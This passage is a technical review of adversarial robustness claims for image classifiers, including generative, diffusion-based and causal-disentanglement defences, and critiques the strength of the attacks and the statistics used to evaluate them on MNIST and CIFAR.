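The adapted Boundary Attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image with about a quarter of the usual ℓ2 budget. The gradient-based C&W attack succeeded on only 3%, so a researcher who relied on gradients would have thought the model highly robust. The 0% on MNIST is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the unadapted version of the same attack succeeded on 36% of the digits.

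The Boundary Attack works along the line between two images, and Fetaya and colleagues examined the likelihood of images on that line. A blend of two MNIST digits was much less likely under the model than either digit, so the detector blocked the path. For CIFAR-10, blends were more likely than real photographs, perhaps because blends are smoother.

The deep Bayes classifier of Li and colleagues also failed a later re-test, as one of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented.

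### Generative classifiers with borrowed features

A generative classifier can model another network's internal features instead of raw pixels. Li and colleagues trained deep Bayes classifiers on features from VGG16, an ordinary image network. Clean accuracy on all ten CIFAR-10 classes rose to about 90%, and the models resisted ℓ∞ attacks better than VGG16 alone. Classifiers that used features from a middle layer were more robust than those that used features from a late one.

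*A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024) combines this idea with deep CAMA. Its VAE models the image and its VGG features as effects of a label, a perturbation m and other factors z. The VAE trains on clean data with m = 0 and infers m when it classifies. In the version published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2025, Zhao and colleagues describe the model as robust to diverse white-box attacks without adversarial training.

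The version with nine VGG layers has 92.48% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, far above deep CAMA. FGSM lowered its accuracy by less than ten points. Under PGD with 30 steps in the ℓ2 norm, its accuracy stayed above 80% at ε = 0.05 and fell to about 50% at ε = 0.1. If these budgets use the standard pixel scale from 0 to 1, the larger one is a fifth of the usual ℓ2 budget. The comparison included VGG16, deep CAMA and three deep Bayes models, but no PGD-trained networks, which are robust at much larger distances.

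The repeated FGSM results may overstate the model's robustness. An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows every perturbation of ℓ2 length ε and many longer ones, so FGSM repeated for 30 steps should do at least as much damage as ℓ2 PGD at the same ε. Yet the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 40% through 30 steps of FGSM, while ℓ2 PGD at 0.1 cut it to about half. Unless the two attacks used different scales, the repeated FGSM attack probably got stuck. AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack would help settle this, but Zhao and colleagues leave black-box attacks to future work.

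They attribute the robustness to better interpretability, but two of their interpretability measures are the perturbation size and the number of attack steps needed to fool a model. Both are measures of robustness, so part of the correlation between interpretability and robustness follows from how they measure interpretability. A more independent measure is the accuracy a model loses when it is retrained without the pixels it appears to rely on. The new model scores highest at 0.74, but the most robust deep Bayes baseline scores 0.43, below the fragile VGG16 at 0.48.

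The graph has the same gap as deep CAMA's. Zhao and colleagues write that a white-box attacker chooses m using the label and the network's weights, but their formula treats m and the label as independent.

### Classifying and purifying with diffusion models

Diffusion models describe photographs much better than VAEs do, so they are a stronger test of the idea, but better modelling alone has not been enough to make classifiers robust. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list a score-based generative classifier, built on a model closely related to diffusion, that had 95.04% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.00% under all three attacks in their comparison.

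Chen, Dong and colleagues had more success in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023). Their method uses a denoiser that takes a label as an extra input. As before, x_t is the image with noise n added at level t, and n_θ is the network's prediction of that noise. The log-likelihood of an image under label y has the lower bound

log p(x|y) ≥ −E_{t,n}[ w_t ‖n_θ(x_t, t, y) − n‖₂² ] + constant

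The classifier therefore picks the label that lets the network remove noise most accurately. If the weighted error is 120 with "cat" as the label and 124 with "dog", it picks "cat". With ten labels and 1,000 noise levels, a full calculation needs 10,000 denoising results for one image.

The full method, the robust diffusion classifier (RDC), first changes the input slightly to raise its likelihood. On CIFAR-100, this step raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.06% to 53.12%. An adversarially trained network in the same comparison had 42.67%, so the diffusion classifier beat it only with the extra step.

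This extra step is a form of purification. DiffPure, for instance, adds noise to the attacked image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the perturbation too. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. With a noise level of a_t = 0.9 and pixel values from 0 to 1, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about ten times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. More noise hides the perturbation better but also erases details that the classifier needs.

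Schott and colleagues had already objected to earlier purifiers of this type because the classifier behind the purifier is as fragile as before, so an attacker only has to find a perturbation that survives purification. Many adversarial images also look normal, so a purifier may detect nothing to correct.

The measured robustness of DiffPure depends greatly on the attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 81.40% under an attack that approximates the gradient (BPDA) and averages over random draws (EOT). Under AutoAttack at the same ℓ∞ budget, its robust accuracy is 53.12%. The two evaluations used slightly different versions, with clean accuracies of 89.02% and 87.50%, but this can't explain the 28-point gap. The gap is consistent with *Auto-ART*, which describes diffusion purifiers whose early scores came from flawed gradients and single trials.

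### How CausalDiff separates the two signals

CausalDiff combines purification with a causal model. It splits the information in an image into s, the causal signal that determines the label, and z, the confounder signal that covers everything else, such as a horse's colour or the background. The label is an effect of s, whereas in deep CAMA's graph it is a cause of the image.

Both signals control the layers of a denoising network. If h is the output of a layer, the new output is z_s · h + s_b, where the model computes the scale z_s from z and the shift s_b from s. The label signal can thus push the image in a new direction, while the other signal can only strengthen or weaken what is there. Training minimises

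α · (denoising error) + γ · CE(label predicted from s) + η · I(s; z) + λ · KL( p(s, z|x) ‖ prior )

I(s; z) is an upper estimate of the mutual information between the signals, which is zero if they are independent. The last term limits how much image detail the signals can carry.

Classification has three stages:

1. Five gradient steps change the image so that an unconditional diffusion model removes noise from it more accurately.
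2. An encoder proposes s and z, and ten further steps adjust them until they explain the purified image well.
3. A small classifier predicts the label from s alone.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues first tested the causal structure on 2,000 artificial data points. Under the strongest PGD attack, accuracy was 71.8% with the separation term and 61.4% without it, while an ordinary network's accuracy had already fallen to zero under weaker attacks. They generated the data from the exact causal graph that the model assumes, so the result shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold.

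### What the 86.39% covers

On CIFAR-10, *CausalDiff* reports an average robustness of 86.39%, the unweighted mean of its results against three attacks: AutoAttack in ℓ∞ at 8/255, AutoAttack in ℓ2 at 0.5, and StAdv with a limit of 0.05. StAdv moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The average excludes the BPDA and EOT attack.

| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack ℓ∞ | AutoAttack ℓ2 | StAdv | Mean of the three attacks |
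|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training in ℓ∞, with images from EDM | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% | 47.85% |
| DiffPure | 87.50% | 53.12% | 75.59% | 12.89% | 47.20% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% | 82.38% |
| CausalDiff without causal inference | 83.20% | 74.61% | 75.59% | 82.23% | 77.48% |
| CausalDiff without purification | 91.21% | 69.14% | 84.96% | 91.21% | 81.77% |
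| CausalDiff | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.33% | 89.84% | 86.39% |

EDM is a diffusion model that draws better images than the one inside CausalDiff.

An attacker who could choose among the three attacks for each image would leave CausalDiff with at most 83.01% accuracy. The mean also exaggerates CausalDiff's lead over adversarial training. The lead is 38.5 points when the mean includes StAdv and 14.4 points when it doesn't. StAdv is a fair test of robustness to unfamiliar attacks, and adversarial training clearly fails it, but the mean gives this attack a third of the weight.

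Part of the improvement comes from the purification settings. An earlier purifier based on the same type of diffusion model scored 53.32% under AutoAttack in ℓ∞. Zhang, Chen and colleagues restricted the noise to the 50 lowest levels, and their version reached 74.61% with an ordinary classifier. Adding the causal stages raised this by 8.4 points. The change in noise levels therefore appears to have mattered more than the causal stages.

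Several details suggest that the attacks were too weak. Without purification, CausalDiff has 91.21% accuracy both before and after StAdv, so the attack may not have fooled a single image. The BPDA and EOT attack lowers the full model's accuracy by less than two points, to 88.48%, while AutoAttack lowers it considerably more. The purification step draws random numbers, but *CausalDiff* lists the components of standard AutoAttack, not those of the version that averages gradients over such draws. Zhang, Chen and colleagues computed gradients through the whole pipeline for their white-box attacks, but they report no test that combines this with averaging.

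Such a test would take a lot of computation. One prediction uses five denoising passes for purification and 100 for causal inference, and each needs a backward pass. An attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step would need about 210,000 denoising passes per image. The results in the table are consistent with a sample of 512 test images, the same number DiffPure's developers used. With 512 images, a score of 83.01% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.3 points.

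Some of the baselines are also questionable. *CausalDiff* reports 24.36% accuracy for CausalAdv-M under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the original CausalAdv paper reported 51.56%. The two versions may differ in training or architecture, but the lower figure isn't a reliable measure of the method's robustness.

On CIFAR-100, CausalDiff's accuracy under AutoAttack is 56.25%, three points higher than RDC's, but its clean accuracy is 65.62%, compared with RDC's 80.47%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues blame too few training images per class and the weaker diffusion model.

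### The adversarially trained networks to beat

Diffusion models have also improved adversarial training. A diffusion model generates many labelled images in the style of the training set, and the attack alters both these and the real images during training. The classifier therefore trains on far more varied images and is less likely to overfit. Once trained, it labels images without the diffusion model.

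Training on better generated images makes classifiers much more robust. In the comparison by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, training with images from DDPM, an older diffusion model, gave 63.28% accuracy under AutoAttack in ℓ∞. Training with images from EDM, as Wang, Pang and colleagues did in 2023, gave 70.90%, close to the figure they reported. The 2025 vision transformer from Wu and colleagues, also trained on generated images, reaches 74.97%, and its clean accuracy is higher than that of RDC or CausalDiff.

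By these figures, RDC matches the best adversarially trained network in ℓ∞, and CausalDiff is about eight points ahead of both. The RobustBench leaderboard excludes classifiers with random steps, so it can't be used to check this lead. The adversarially trained networks are easier to test, because they need only one forward pass per prediction and give the same answer every time. Their scores are therefore less likely to fall much under a better attack.

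The main weakness of adversarially trained networks is still that their robustness depends on the attack used in training. The network trained with EDM images against ℓ∞ attacks has 69.73% accuracy under ℓ2 AutoAttack, while the same method trained against ℓ2 attacks reaches 84.77%. That comes within 1.6 points of CausalDiff, a difference of eight images in a sample of 512. But the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy falls to 53.32% under ℓ∞ attacks and 5.08% under StAdv.

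## How did four causal networks fare under the same seven attacks?

Designers of causal networks usually test their own models, each with a different network and set of attacks. *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Models* (Ness, Marijan and Bose, 2023) tests four causal networks against the same seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two models trained with PGD-10 kept the most accuracy under attack on all three image sets.

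In their peer-reviewed CIKM 2023 paper, Ness and colleagues emphasise a different result, that models lost less accuracy under attack when their causal and confounder signals depended less on each other. This correlation relies heavily on one model and on how they measured robustness. They also ran no control that could distinguish the effect of separating these signals from the effect of PGD training.

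### The four models

| Model | How it separates the signals | Adversarial training | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | Two projections of the features | PGD-10 at 8/255 | ResNet-18 |
| DICE | A mask over the pixels | PGD-10 at 8/255 | ResNet-18 |
| CaaM | Attention weights | None | ResNet-18 |
| Deep CAMA | Separate encoders | None, but some training images are shifted | Its own VAE |

CaaM, the causal attention module, comes from a 2021 paper on recognising objects in unusual surroundings, so its designers did not intend it as a defence. For each feature x, an attention mechanism computes a number z and splits the feature in two:

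c = σ(z) · x

s = σ(−z) · x = (1 − σ(z)) · x

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. If x is 2 and the weight is 0.75, the causal part c is 1.5 and the confounder part s is 0.5. The program then sorts the training images into groups with similar confounder parts (four in this study) and uses these groups for the back-door adjustment.

The two parts always add up to the original feature, but they can still depend on each other. For example, if the weight were 0.75 for every feature of every image, s would always be a third of c.

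Ness and colleagues gave CaaM, CausalAdv and DICE the same type of network to make the comparison fairer, but rebuilt deep CAMA from scratch with its original architecture. For both CIFAR datasets, they used the version its designers had made for a two-class task and left out the test-time fine-tuning, so low clean accuracy on ten or a hundred classes was to be expected.

The comparison used each model's checkpoint with the best accuracy on clean validation images. This may have put CausalAdv and DICE at a disadvantage, because PGD-trained networks can lose robustness late in training.

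### The attacks

| Attack | Norm | Listed budget | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | ℓ2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| PGD-40 | ℓ2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| PGD-20 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 2/255 |
| PGD-40 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | One full step |
| C&W, 20 steps | ℓ2 | 1.0 | Learning rate 0.01 |
| C&W, 40 steps | ℓ2 | 1.0 | Learning rate 0.01 |

All seven are white-box attacks that use the model's gradients. Three use the same norm and budget that CausalAdv and DICE used in training. The ℓ2 attacks test whether the robustness from that training carries over to another norm, and their budget is twice the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

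The main results are averages over the seven attacks, which can hide large differences between them. CaaM's average of 4.5% on CIFAR-10, for example, could mean 4.5% under every attack, or 31.5% under FGSM and zero under the other six.

### Accuracy under attack

Ness and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in two ways. The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus mean accuracy under attack, and the relative drop is that difference divided by clean accuracy. The absolute drops below are calculated from their published accuracies.

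| Images | Model | Clean | Mean under attack | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CausalAdv | 99.3% | 97.4% | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| MNIST | DICE | 99.1% | 97.0% | 2.1 | 2.1% |
| MNIST | Deep CAMA | 95.6% | 81.8% | 13.8 | 14.5% |
| MNIST | CaaM | 99.6% | 18.3% | 81.3 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CausalAdv | 80.5% | 45.4% | 35.1 | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DICE | 79.3% | 39.7% | 39.6 | 49.9% |
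| CIFAR-10 | Deep CAMA | 35.1% | 23.3% | 11.8 | 33.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CaaM | 83.6% | 4.5% | 79.1 | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CausalAdv | 52.4% | 23.7% | 28.7 | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | DICE | 52.1% | 22.3% | 29.8 | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep CAMA | 15.2% | 9.2% | 6.0 | 39.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CaaM | 54.7% | 1.7% | 53.0 | 96.8% |

On CIFAR-10, CausalAdv has the highest accuracy under attack, almost twice that of deep CAMA, but deep CAMA has the smallest drop in accuracy by either measure. CausalAdv is the better choice for use under attack because it labels more attacked images correctly.

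The absolute drop in accuracy favours inaccurate models, because a model cannot lose more accuracy than it starts with. Deep CAMA starts at 15.2% on CIFAR-100, so it can lose at most 15.2 points, barely half of what CausalAdv lost. On CIFAR-10, deep CAMA would lose 35.1 points if an attack fooled it on every image. CausalAdv lost the same amount but still labels 45.4% of the images correctly.

The relative drop removes this ceiling, but it can still make an inaccurate model look robust. A classifier that gives every image the same label has 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with or without an attack, so both of its drops are zero. Drops are informative only when the models have similar clean accuracy, as CausalAdv, DICE and CaaM do here.

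### How distance correlation measures separation

Ness and colleagues used distance correlation to measure how well each model separates its two signals. Ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships. For example, if one quantity takes the values −1, 0 and 1 and another is its square, their ordinary correlation is zero, even though the first completely determines the second.

Distance correlation looks at whether images that are far apart in one signal also tend to be far apart in the other. For N images, the program does the following:

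1. It computes the distance between the causal signals of every pair of images, which gives a table A* with N rows and N columns. It makes a table B* in the same way for the confounder signals.
2. From each entry it subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds the mean of the whole table. This gives the centred tables A and B.
3. It multiplies matching entries, averages the products and takes the square root:

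dCov(C, S) = √( (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ )

4. It rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1:

DC(C, S) = dCov(C, S) / √( dCov(C, C) · dCov(S, S) )

In the example with the squares, the distance correlation is about 0.56, so it detects the relationship. A true value of zero means the signals are independent. The method only compares distances within each signal, so one signal can be a short list of numbers and the other an image.

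The separation score is 1 − DC(C, S), and higher values mean less dependence:

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CAMA | 0.916 | 0.930 | 0.905 | 0.917 |
| CausalAdv | 0.715 | 0.845 | 0.896 | 0.819 |
| DICE | 0.743 | 0.332 | 0.196 | 0.424 |
| CaaM | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.315 | 0.132 |

CaaM's low scores are unsurprising, since it makes both signals from the same features. DICE's score falls from 0.743 on MNIST to 0.196 on CIFAR-100, although Ness and colleagues describe separation as largely independent of the image set.

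A model can get a high separation score without isolating the object from its background. A confounder signal made of random noise, for example, would score almost perfectly because noise is independent of the causal signal. Ness and colleagues therefore also trained a decoder network to reconstruct each image from the confounder signal, and compared its error with that of a decoder whose input was always a list of ones. The resulting score is near zero if the signal doesn't help reconstruct the image. CausalAdv scored 0.006, compared with 0.460 for CaaM. CausalAdv's confounder signal was also nearly independent of the image, with a distance correlation of 0.128. Its high separation score may therefore mean that its confounder signal contains little information of any kind, including information about backgrounds.

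The choice of score also matters. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) compared several measures of separation with a score for how stable an internal signal stays when other factors in the data are changed. Most measures correlated weakly or negatively with that score, and only minimality had a consistently strong positive correlation. This stability differs from adversarial robustness, but the result is a reason not to treat any one measure of separation as standard.

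### The reported correlation

Across the twelve combinations of four models and three image sets, Ness and colleagues found a correlation of −0.820 (p = 0.001) between separation score and absolute drop, meaning that better-separated models tended to have smaller drops. They consider this strong evidence that causal separation helps robustness.

The result depends on the measure of robustness:

| Measure | Correlation with separation | p-value |
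|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | −0.820 | 0.001 |
| Relative drop | −0.720 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.429 | Not significant |
| Clean accuracy | −0.275 | Not significant |

The correlation with accuracy under attack, the measure closest to robust accuracy, is the weaker of the two and could easily be due to chance. Deep CAMA accounts for much of the difference between them. It has the best separation on every image set but mediocre accuracy under attack, and its absolute drops are small because its clean accuracy is low.

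If a better attack had reduced deep CAMA's accuracy to zero on both CIFAR datasets, its absolute drops would have risen to 35.1 and 15.2 percentage points, but the correlation over all twelve data points would still be −0.76. This correlation is poor evidence that separation protects a model, because it would hardly change even if the best-separated model failed completely.

CaaM has an even larger influence. Without its three points, the correlation with the absolute drop shrinks from −0.82 to −0.48 and is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.19). The correlation with the relative drop shrinks from −0.72 to −0.36. But CaaM also had no adversarial training, and an ordinary ResNet-18 would probably lose most of its accuracy under these attacks too. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 3.5% accuracy under a 20-step attack, similar to CaaM's average of 4.5%.

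The p-values also assume twelve independent observations, but the study has four designs, each tested three times. When separation and drop are averaged for each design, the correlation is −0.89 but the p-value rises to 0.11. The four designs fall in exactly the predicted order, but chance would produce a perfect ordering of four designs, in one direction or the other, about one time in twelve.

Ness and colleagues computed 20 correlations between five measures of the signals and four measures of accuracy. Six have p-values below 0.05, compared with the one expected by chance if the tests were independent. Some of these six may reflect differences between the image sets. For example, models whose causal signal depended more on the image had higher clean accuracy (r = 0.741). This dependence is between 0.681 and 0.692 for all four models on MNIST, and lower in every case on the CIFAR collections.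 MNIST is also by far the easiest set to classify, so this correlation could arise even if the dependence had no effect on accuracy.

### Comparisons that separate the two explanations

Comparing models on the same image set removes differences in difficulty. On CIFAR-100, CaaM's signals are better separated than DICE's, with scores of 0.315 and 0.196, but CaaM has 1.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 22.3% for DICE. This is the opposite of what we would expect if separation were the main cause of robustness, whereas PGD training predicts the order correctly. This is one pair of models, and they differ in other ways, but it is the only pair with the same type of network in which separation and PGD training predict opposite results.

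On MNIST, among the three models other than CaaM, the absolute drop increases with separation, from 1.9 points for CausalAdv to 2.1 for DICE and 13.8 for deep CAMA. The model with the best separation is again the one without PGD training.

Ness and colleagues also tracked separation during training for deep CAMA on CIFAR-10 and DICE on CIFAR-100, and it fell in both models. They interpret the fall as the separation that the designs encourage, but by their own definition a lower score means that the signals had become more dependent. In DICE, separation later began to rise while accuracy under PGD-40 fell, so better separation did not bring greater robustness, at least in this run. They suggest that overfitting may explain this pattern, which would fit the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found in ordinary PGD training.

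### How strong were the attacks?

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* takes from Carlini and colleagues three requirements for a sound test: adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks, and a check that the attacks have converged. Ness and colleagues report no adaptive attack. Their attacks vary somewhat in norm and loss, but all of them need gradients. They also did not run AutoAttack, which Zhang, Gong and colleagues had already used on CausalAdv.

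The two ℓ∞ versions of PGD are also a poor check of convergence, because they differ in both the number of steps and the step size. PGD-40 takes larger steps, so it can miss a perturbation that PGD-20 would find. If the two gave the same accuracy, the extra steps might not have helped, or the larger steps might have cancelled their benefit. Running both with the same step size would have avoided this problem.

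On MNIST, a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1) is small, since Mądry and colleagues used 0.3. The ℓ2 attacks are the harder test, because a change of 8/255 to all 784 pixels has an ℓ2 length of only 0.88, within the ℓ2 budget of 1.0. CausalAdv and DICE both keep about 97% accuracy at these settings, so the MNIST results are weak evidence of which is more robust. CaaM's 18.3% accuracy is more informative, since even these small changes made it misclassify most digits.

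According to Zhang, Zhang and Li, deep CAMA draws random samples for every prediction, so an attack on it should average the gradient over several draws. Ness and colleagues don't report doing this, although the software library they used, Torchattacks, includes a version of PGD that does (Kim, 2020).

Deep CAMA's small drops may therefore come partly from attacks that did not suit it. A later test supports this suspicion. In *CausalDiff*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on three of the four designs, using CIFAR-10. The relative drops follow from their accuracies:

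| Model | Clean | AutoAttack ℓ∞ | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 82.85% | 37.51% | 54.7% |
| CausalAdv-M | 70.22% | 24.36% | 65.3% |
| CausalAdv-T | 83.71% | 8.76% | 89.5% |
| Deep CAMA | 32.19% | 3.38% | 89.5% |

Deep CAMA's clean accuracy is close to the 35.1% that Ness and colleagues measured, but its relative drop rises from 33.6% to 89.5%, taking it from the smallest drop of the designs to a tie for the largest. The CausalAdv results are less trustworthy because CausalAdv-M did much better in its designers' own tests. The two sets of results show that deep CAMA's apparent robustness can disappear under a different set of attacks, although they are not a controlled comparison.

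### Does the Carlini-Wagner attack respect its budget?

Ness and colleagues list a budget of 1.0 for the two C&W attacks, but the Torchattacks library doesn't enforce it. The library's FGSM code takes the budget as a setting called "eps". Its C&W code accepts only the weight c, a confidence level κ, the number of steps and the learning rate, and it never compares the length of the perturbation with a limit.

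The attack writes the altered image as x′ = ½(tanh w + 1), which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, and searches for the w that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ, −κ )

The first term is the penalty on length, and the second is the Carlini-Wagner margin with its sign reversed and a floor of −κ. Ness and colleagues set c to 1 and κ to 0. The program returns the shortest successful perturbation it finds, however long. To impose a budget of 1.0, they would have had to discard longer perturbations afterwards, and they don't describe doing so.

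With a learning rate of 0.01, 20 steps can change a mid-grey pixel by about 0.1. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changed that much, the perturbation would have an ℓ2 length of about 5.5. The penalty will usually keep it much shorter, but it doesn't cap the length at the listed budget of 1.0, so some of the successful attacks counted against a model may exceed that budget.

Other features weaken the attack. Kim left out the original method's search for the best value of c because it takes too long. The code also checks the total loss of a batch at regular intervals and stops the attack on the whole batch if the loss has risen since the last check. With deep CAMA, an unlucky random draw could raise the loss and end the attack early.

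Black pixels cause another problem for the C&W attacks. A pixel value of exactly 0 corresponds to w = −∞, where tanh is flat and the gradient is zero, so the attack never changes the pixel. The background of most MNIST digits is exactly black, so unless Ness and colleagues rescaled the digits first, the attacks could change only the pen strokes and their grey edges.

The C&W results can therefore understate or overstate a model's robustness, and a reader cannot tell which from an average over seven attacks. The other five results don't have this problem because PGD in the same library enforces its budget. Reporting each attack separately, along with the lengths of the C&W perturbations, would make the results easier to interpret.

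### What the study shows about PGD training

The comparison with CaaM is good evidence that PGD-10 training makes causal networks robust to this set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, CausalAdv and DICE are 35 to 41 points more accurate than CaaM under attack, and only three to four points less accurate on clean images. Flaws in the C&W attacks can't explain the whole gap, because those attacks account for only two of the seven results and can shift the average by at most 29 points.

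The comparison can't isolate the effect of PGD training, because the three designs also differ in how they separate the signals. Most of the runs needed to distinguish the two explanations are missing, as the mean accuracies under attack on CIFAR-10 show:

| Design, all with ResNet-18 | Ordinary training | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|
| No separation | Not tested | Not tested |
| CaaM | 4.5% | Not tested |
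| DICE | Not tested | 39.7% |
| CausalAdv | Not tested | 45.4% |

If PGD training explains the results, a plain ResNet-18 trained with PGD-10 should score close to CausalAdv and DICE, and CaaM should catch up with them once it has the same training. If separation explains the results, CausalAdv should stay well ahead of CaaM when neither is trained on attacks. Both could contribute, and the completed table would show roughly how much each does.

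In the CausalAdv paper's ablation, adding the causal terms to PGD training raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.0 points. In the study by Ness and colleagues, CausalAdv beat CaaM by 40.9 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the networks and attacks differ, but they suggest that PGD training accounts for most of CausalAdv's lead.

### Changing the separation within one model

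The completed table would still compare designs that differ in many details. A more direct test would be to train one design several times, changing only the strength of the term that separates the signals, and measure both separation and robust accuracy. Repeating each setting with different random seeds would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

*Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) applies this approach to a different supposed link. It changes the training to make a network's explanations more or less stable under attack. Accuracy under attack stayed about the same, so the paper concludes that the two kinds of robustness have no inherent connection. A correlation across already trained models could not have established this.

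The closest existing test of causal separation is in *CausalDiff*, where Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained their diffusion-based model with and without the term that makes its two signals independent. On CIFAR-10, without the purification step, robust accuracy was 69.14% with the term and 65.04% without it. This is better evidence for separation than the correlation across four designs, because nearly everything else stayed the same. The gain of about four points is much smaller than the differences between designs in the study by Ness and colleagues. But the model draws random samples, so part of the gain could come from the attack rather than the separation.

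In the newest work in this line, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained HICAT and its predecessor DHAT with the same architectures, data and training schedules, which makes the comparison more careful than earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, HICAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.1 to 1.7 points higher on three wide residual networks and a ResNet-50. The comparison is also narrower. Both methods are designed to reduce the influence of the background, so the results show the benefit of doing so selectively but not whether separating the signals helps at all.
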